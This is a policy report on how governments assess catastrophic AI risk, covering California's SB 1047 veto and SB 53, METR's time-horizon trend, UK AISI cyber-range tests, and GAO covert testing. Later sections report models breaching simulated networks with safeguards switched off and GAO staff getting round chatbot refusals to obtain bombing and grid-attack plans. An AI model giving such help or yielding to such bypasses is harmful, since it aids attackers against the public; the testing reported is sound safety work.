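# Government Reviews of Catastrophic Risk from AI: What Evidence and Trend Analysis Can and Cannot Establish

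## What a trajectory analysis is and why California asked for one

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which legislators had written to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The same day he asked a group of experts for a "trajectory analysis", meaning an assessment of where AI capabilities and their risks are heading, based on measurements over time and reasoned projection. Other governments have commissioned studies with a similar purpose, including the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Such reviews are difficult to write because nobody has yet been able to study the disasters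 that worry governments most.

An AI model is a computer program that learns tasks from data, and training a large one takes an enormous amount of computing. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost $100 million or more in computing to train, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger Zvi. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, Fortune (2024) reported when the State Assembly passed the bill. They would also have had to build in a way to shut a model down and submit it to outside testing, and the state attorney general could have sued those who did not comply. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the work.

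One reason Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* for refusing to sign the bill was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law ignoring them could give the public "a false sense of security". Bengio and colleagues later found that capability gains come increasingly from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. This gives his argument some support, because outsiders can now infer less from the size of the initial training run.

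Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system is used. A large model doing something trivial would have faced the same strict standard as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. This objection fits everyday harms, such as a bad medical decision, better than the harms SB 1047 was about. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, so the setting the company intended it for matters little.

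Newsom also would not settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Yet in the same message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence.

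### The two tasks

*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) describes two projects that Newsom assigned that day. In one, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help develop "guardrails" for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They were to focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of what frontier models can do and the risks that come with those capabilities. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the resulting report the following June.

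Newsom did not define "trajectory analysis" in either document, and the wording changed between them. In the veto message, the analysis covers systems and capabilities. The press release adds "attendant risks", which makes the task much harder. Testers can give a series of models the same test and plot the scores, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk of a mass-casualty event. The choice of subject is also odd, because the governor asked for a study of frontier models after arguing that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones.

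The other task went to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*. It requires Cal OES to analyse, "as appropriate", the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties, and to send legislators a high-level summary every year. The agency had already been working with frontier AI companies on risks to energy infrastructure, and had brought power companies together to share information about threats and security strategies. In his *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) directed it to do the same assessment with water providers and then the communications sector.

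Li and the other experts were to start with the models and assess what they can do now or will soon be able to do, while Cal OES starts with a power station or waterworks and assesses what could break it. An estimate of catastrophic risk needs both kinds of knowledge, but Newsom did not explain in the announcement how anyone would combine them.

### Frontier models, catastrophe and risk

A frontier model ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and Bengio and colleagues also define the frontier by capability. California's legislators again used computation instead. SB 53, the narrower law they passed a year after the veto, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must count later rounds of training too, which answers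 part of Newsom's objection to size. A model trained with fewer operations that had the best scores in the world would be a frontier model by Bengio and colleagues' definition, but not by California's. The legislators seem to have foreseen this problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage, and legislators have to choose where that scale begins. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The present law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured,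 or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 people, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. An attack that did $700 million in damage and hurt nobody would have met SB 1047's damage threshold but would not meet SB 53's. SB 53's threshold also excludes a thousand small frauds that together cost $2 billion, because no single incident is large enough.

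The size of the harm is only part of SB 53's definition of catastrophe. A frontier model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or itself carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Wiener had told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that large models might make it easier for people to shut down the electric grid. If human hackers did that with a model's help, the blackout would seem to fall outside the definition, however many people died, because the model would not have carried out the attack itself. Bengio and colleagues found that humans working with AI was also the main pattern in cyber operations, based on evidence up to December 2025. A review that used the law's definition could therefore leave out one of the cases its readers would most expect.

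Risk itself has two parts. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss per year = probability per year × size of the loss

Two risks with the same expected loss can leave very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one kind of accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year and costs $10 million, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year in both cases, but 20 years of records have an 88% chance of including at least one of the smaller accidents and only a 0.2% chance of including one of the larger. California's definition gives numbers for the harm but not for its probability, and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

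Much of the debate about AI concerns marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do with earlier tools. If a would-be poisoner can find the same recipe in a library, a chatbot that recites it adds little. The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning what the new model is compared with. Bengio and colleagues include existing AI models in the baseline, but they warn that each release may then add an acceptably small amount of risk while the total grows large. If ten releases in a row each raised the yearly chance of some harm by 10% over its previous level, the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as it began. SB 53 uses a similar idea with a firmer baseline. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a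 dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

### The evidence dilemma

Newsom's veto message calls for acting before a catastrophe and for acting on empirical evidence. Doing both is hard because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can be hard to remove later. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

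On this account, evidence is scarce partly because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release do not reliably show what will happen afterwards. It is also scarce because companies keep much of what they know to themselves, including what went wrong during development. The shortage is uneven. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for instance, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The dilemma is worst for these future risks, which include most of what people mean by catastrophe.

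Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not judge which mistake would be worse. That depends largely on whether the mistake can be reversed. A legislature can, at least in principle, repeal a clumsy rule, but nobody can reverse a mass poisoning. This difference favours acting early, though not every early action. For example, broad restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws, which Bengio and colleagues discuss, could hinder the people who repair those flaws as well as those who exploit them.

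Commissioning a study helps when a few months of work can settle the question, but otherwise it amounts to deciding to wait. The Californian experts took nearly nine months to report, and SB 53 became law a year to the day after the veto. That time may have been well spent, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the law as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. But people who think the danger was already serious in 2024 will count the year's delay against the review, and they can reasonably ask what it found that could justify the wait.

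### Five kinds of claim

Newsom and Wiener could disagree about whether SB 1047 had an empirical basis partly because neither said what claim the evidence was supposed to support. A review of catastrophic risk can make at least five kinds of claim, and the example of an attack on a power grid shows how much they differ.

| Kind of claim | What it would be for a power grid |
|---|---|
| Capability | A particular model can find and exploit a flaw in the control software that electric utilities use. |
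| Trend | New models complete more of the steps of such an intrusion each year, at a rate one can state. |
| Pathway | An attacker with such a model could get from the first break-in to a blackout that kills dozens of people. |
| Probability | The chance of such a blackout within five years has a certain value, and AI accounts for a certain part of it. |
| Response | The state should require a particular safeguard of AI developers or of utilities. |

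A claim that a model has a capability needs a test, and one clear success is enough to establish it. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. The test also has to resemble the task in the claim. Bengio and colleagues warn that most tests cover isolated skills, and that results from tests where the model can read a program's source code do not transfer reliably to settings where an attacker cannot see the code. One AI system placed in the top 3% in picoCTF 2025, a hacking contest at high-school level, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional contest. Those scores are old for this field, but they still show why "the model can hack" is too vague to test until someone specifies what the model is supposed to hack and under what conditions.

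Establishing a trend requires taking the same measurement on models from different dates, so a single alarming result isn't enough. Even a measured trend doesn't show where the danger begins. Models might go from completing 20% of the steps in a simulated intrusion into a power grid to completing 80%, and still be unable to complete the one step needed to cut the power.

Whether a pathway is workable is largely a question for engineers. Bengio and colleagues describe a typical cyberattack as a chain of steps in which attackers identify a target and its weaknesses, develop and deploy their means of attack, and keep their access until they have achieved their aim. An attack on a grid also has physical steps. The attackers have to use their access to a utility's network to open circuit breakers, and the power has to stay off while repair crews try to restore it. The number of deaths then depends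 on things like the weather and how much fuel hospital generators have. Most people who test AI models lack the knowledge of these matters that utility operators have, which is a good argument for the Cal OES half of the governor's request.

A workable path may still go unused, so estimating the probability of a blackout requires knowing how many groups would want to black out a state, how often they try and how often defenders stop them. To estimate AI's contribution, an analyst must also estimate how often attackers would have succeeded without it. Bengio and colleagues found that what is known about attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which seldom allow anyone to say with confidence that AI made the difference. A rise in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders have become better at noticing them. In November 2025 one AI developer reported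 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. This is strong evidence of a capability, since it happened outside the laboratory, and it supports some links in a pathway. But it provides almost no evidence about the probability of a deadly blackout, because it does not show how many such attackers there are or whether any of them has an interest in the grid.

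The response claim is different because it depends on what the safeguard changes and what it costs. Suppose a blackout would do $10 billion of damage and a safeguard would halve its probability. If the yearly chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the safeguard saves an expected $50 million a year. If it falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the expected saving is $500,000 a year. On financial grounds alone, a safeguard that costs $20 million a year is worth buying in the first case but not the second, and no test of the model can establish which case is real. Even people who agree on these numbers may disagree about how much extra to pay to avoid a disaster, or about whether the developer or the utility should bear the cost.

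A government does not always have to establish the other four claims before it acts. Separating a utility's control systems from its office network protects against human intruders as well as automated ones, so a regulator could defend requiring it while knowing very little about trends in AI. An order that stops a developer from releasing a model has no such separate justification, so whoever proposes it has to show what that model would add to the danger.

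## Measuring capability trends and projecting them forward

Trends in AI are hard to measure because a test that separates good models from bad ones in one year is often too easy the next. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, addressed this problem by measuring the tasks models can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. This allows models from 2019 and 2026 to be compared on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the most widely shared pieces of evidence about where AI is heading.

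### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It combines the times of those who succeed using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, for example, the task counts as a two-hour task.

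These people know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the code might need much less time. The timings also rest on less data than the chart suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

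Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the human time, p is the probability that the model completes a task of that length, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log2(t) = α / β.

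METR also publishes an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, put it at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6 in the formula. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly three hours and about a 35% chance of completing a 32-hour task.

The 50% time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for misuse because an attacker can try again, which helps only on the tasks where results are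 mixed.

### The latest figures and the shortage of long tasks

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its measurements in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

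The error bars grew along with the time horizons. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes this uncertainty to the task set, in which only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. With a doubling time of four months, progress from 8.5 to 55 hours would take nearly 11 months. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

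METR responded with longer tasks and published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The human times are now mostly estimates, because paying several engineers to spend a week or a month on each task is expensive. The scale for the newest models therefore depends on somebody's judgement of how long a person would need.

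The effect of errors in the human times depends on the kind of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every human time is too high by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too high by that proportion, and the growth rate is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would change the rate, which is a real possibility when the short tasks have measured times and the long ones have estimates.

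Equal multiples on the chart also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

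### Government tests and a combined index

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary technical work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests abilities closer to the harms that worry governments, such as helping with biology and chemistry, hacking, and acting without supervision. AISI began in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by the time it wrote *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared most results only with governments and AI companies.

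AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around 10% in early 2024, and for the first time a model had completed a task meant for someone with over ten years' experience. AISI also found an improvement in safeguards that capability trends alone would not show. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting round one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

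AISI's estimated doubling time of eight months is more than twice METR's latest figure. The two organisations used different tasks and covered different periods, so neither is necessarily wrong, but a doubling time means little without a named task. The report also became outdated quickly. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built.

Another approach is to combine tests that already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests that let people compare models. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that

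score = σ(s × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a percentage, and s depends on how widely the questions in the benchmark vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With s = 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and one three units better scores 95%. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the computer can find the values of C, D and s that fit all the scores best, and so compare two models that never took the same test.

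The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scores were fitted without using release dates, so the method did not assume the steady rise. A model's score also predicted its METR time horizon well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This makes it less likely that METR's trend comes from an odd choice of tasks. But Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

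A single number also hides differences that matter to a review. The research group Epoch AI maintains a version of this index. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports the reverse order for software engineering alone, with 167 for Fable and 164 for Astra. Someone worried about hacking would care more about the software engineering scores.

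### Projecting a trend forward

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its future value is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months from now and T is the doubling time in months. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI cites doubling times of four to seven months. Over three years, four months gives 36/4 = 9 doublings, or growth of 512 times. Seven months gives 36/7 = 5.1 doublings, or about 35 times. Starting from one work week, the horizon would grow like this:

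| Time from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 work weeks | 3.3 work weeks |
| 2 years | 64 work weeks | 11 work weeks |
| 3 years | 512 work weeks | 35 work weeks |

The projections in the last row range from most of a year's work to about ten years' work, and a careful analyst could defend the doubling time behind either figure.

An error in today's horizon matters much less than an error in T, whose effect grows the further ahead one looks. If the true horizon is half a work week, every entry in the table halves and each milestone arrives one doubling time later. It is often more useful to solve the formula for when models will reach a given level. A year's work is about 50 work weeks, or 5.6 doublings from one week, so models would reach that level in about 23 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower. A legislature could plan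 around that range more easily than around a range of 35 to 512 work weeks.

The formula also assumes that T stays the same. METR tried other shapes on its data up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that climbs to infinity at a fixed date. But small changes in T compound. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% longer than the last, growth over three years is about 106 times, compared with 512 times if T stays at four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, growth is nearly four million times. Given the present error bars, nobody could tell from the first two or three doublings which of these paths growth was following.

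AI may already be changing T by speeding up AI research. METR studied this inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If that continues, a projection with constant T will be too low.

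### What breaks a projection

A benchmark can't track progress once models score near its maximum. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the hardest benchmarks, including the top tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, were still well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on that tier, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software flaws. Even much better models can't score noticeably higher on these tests, so a trend plotted from the scores will flatten even if capabilities keep improving.

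Replacing the tests allows a trend to be extended but changes what it measures. METR (2026) reported at the time that expanding its test suite in January 2026 reduced its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth from about 10 times a year to 17 times a year, although the models themselves had not changed. Estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Publishing its mistakes is a reason to trust an organisation more, but a law that relied on a fixed horizon in hours would have been affected by both revisions within three months.

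Outsiders also see only part of the frontier. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. When it last updated the old suite, it had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a chart of released models lags behind the frontier by an unknown amount. Giving outside testers access only partly helps. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the testers could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but a government still cannot check the finding without the evidence.

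Projections based on computing power are also limited by poor public data. Ho and colleagues tried to work out how much of the gain in capability came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. This was partly because they could measure the effect of extra computing by itself in only three families of models, all made by Meta.

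Ho and colleagues' method also requires an estimate of how much computing each model used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. If an analyst using the method overestimates the newest model's computing by a factor of four, they will attribute about nine months' worth of progress to extra computing when it came from better methods. A government relying on that analysis would overestimate how much limits on chips would slow AI down.

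Kaplan added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computation to train than California's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations. Unless later rounds of training bring them over the threshold, the state's legal definition leaves out some of the most capable models in the world.

### Test scores and real work

The most serious objection to the time horizon is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work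 horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison. Naam had to convert index scores into METR hours, which adds error. Employees also sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's original tasks. But other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though the best model came closer than any had a year before. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

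Whether the gap is growing matters more for projections than how large it is. If models were always 40 times worse at real work than on tests, the doubling time would be the same for both, and real work would follow the test scores after a delay. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, projecting the test scores overstates future ability at real work by more each year. Four months of data from one company cannot show which is happening.

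METR's trend is likely to be a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons development. Developers have made the fastest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because they can train models on huge numbers of attempts. Hacking is such a task, since the attacker soon knows whether an attempt succeeded, whereas developing a biological weapon involves slow laboratory work and results that are hard to interpret. A review that applied one doubling time to both would mislead its readers.

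### How earlier statements turned out

Official reports have described the limits of AI for long enough that their descriptions can be compared with later progress. In October 2023 the British government published a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit that listed difficulty staying coherent over long tasks as one weakness of frontier models. This was accurate, given GPT-4's time horizon of about four minutes. In January 2025 the first edition of the International AI Safety Report said that AI could not independently complete long projects, such as several days of programming or research.

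That limit lasted less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's figure of a work week followed in November. The old statement is still partly true, because people choose the tasks and, if the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, models are reliable only on jobs of about a day. But an official who had treated "cannot do multi-day projects" as a lasting fact would have been badly wrong within one budget cycle.

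The 2025 report was more cautious about the future than about the present. It recorded that experts thought capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. "Slowly" now looks wrong for tasks whose results a computer can check, and "extremely rapidly" is at least arguable. Almost no outcome could have contradicted such a wide range. The range accurately reflected experts' disagreement, but it gave policymakers no probabilities to plan with.

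Numerical projections were easier to prove wrong, but they were fairly accurate, and most of their errors were underestimates. GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes in March 2023. Projecting from there to September 2026 gives about four hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 97 hours if it doubles every four. METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week, which is between the two. Ho and colleagues found that extending their index from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the next year, because models that reason at length before answering arrived just after that date.

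The best test is a forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR, because it was made before the measurements it is compared with. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March Cotra already thought the prediction looked too low, and METR's November figure is close to 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but it is hard to find a projection from this period that was too high on METR's own measure. Naam's comparison suggests, however, that the same projections may have been far too high for real work.

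### What a trend can support

These measurements directly support two of the five kinds of claim a review can make: that a particular model completes certain tasks at a certain rate, and that the length of tasks newer models can complete is growing at a rate with known error bars. Establishing these claims for the attack on a power grid would require a series of tests on utility control software. METR's general chart is a reason to run such tests but cannot replace them.

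Capability trends help only indirectly in assessing a pathway to catastrophe, by suggesting when models might manage a step they fail today. They are almost no help in estimating the probability of catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to attack.

Trends do support one modest conclusion about how often a government should review its response. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. California took a year to get from the veto to SB 53, and its Department of Technology will review the definition of a frontier model every year. Even if the department gets the definition right each time, by the next review it will be relying on measurements of models much weaker than the current ones.

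## Testing dangerous capabilities in models and in people

A government can test whether AI could help cause a particular disaster by having models or people attempt the dangerous steps under controlled conditions. In a capability evaluation, testers give the task to a model, often with its safeguards removed. In an uplift trial, they give it to two groups of people, one with AI help and one without. In one prominent experiment published in 2026, OpenAI's newest models broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. In another, novices in a biology laboratory did about as badly with AI as without it.

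### Simulated break-ins

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses what it calls cyber ranges to test whole attacks instead of isolated skills. It describes its earlier ranges as simulated networks in which experts have set up a chain of weaknesses for the model to work through by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

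AISI concluded from this result that Mythos could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had a way in, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The test range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

A newer version of Mythos then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The increase is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. This result matters more for a review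 of catastrophic risk, because Cooling Tower resembles an attack on a power grid more closely than the other tests do.

AISI next built "Zero Energy", a range meant to resist attack. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

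| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but if its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 5%.

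GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen on its ranges before. AISI also agreed with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that level is being able to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

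Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, among other limits of the test, that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access. But such safeguards depend on the company controlling access to the model, and they offer little protection once anyone can download a comparable one. AISI found in 2025 that these open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber ability. It later measured a smaller gap, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match the most recent jumps.

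The lack of active defenders probably makes the models look more dangerous than they would be against a real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring them. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. The test could not show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access.

AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no login details, but they started as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately. But the models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, so there were fewer ways in but less to search.

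These tests do not show whether a model could black out a well-run power utility. Mythos completed an industrial range, and the Astra models completed one that simulated a hardened office network, but neither range combined industrial controls with strong defences. A real attacker would have to deal with both, as well as with the people on duty.

### Testing the safeguards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested publicly available models with their safeguards on. In spring 2026, its staff covertly asked four of the most widely used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, for help planning attacks. All four provided it, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Two produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for a physical attack on the electrical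 grid, each in less than 12 hours.

The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques. The staff then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check whether the plans were workable. Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

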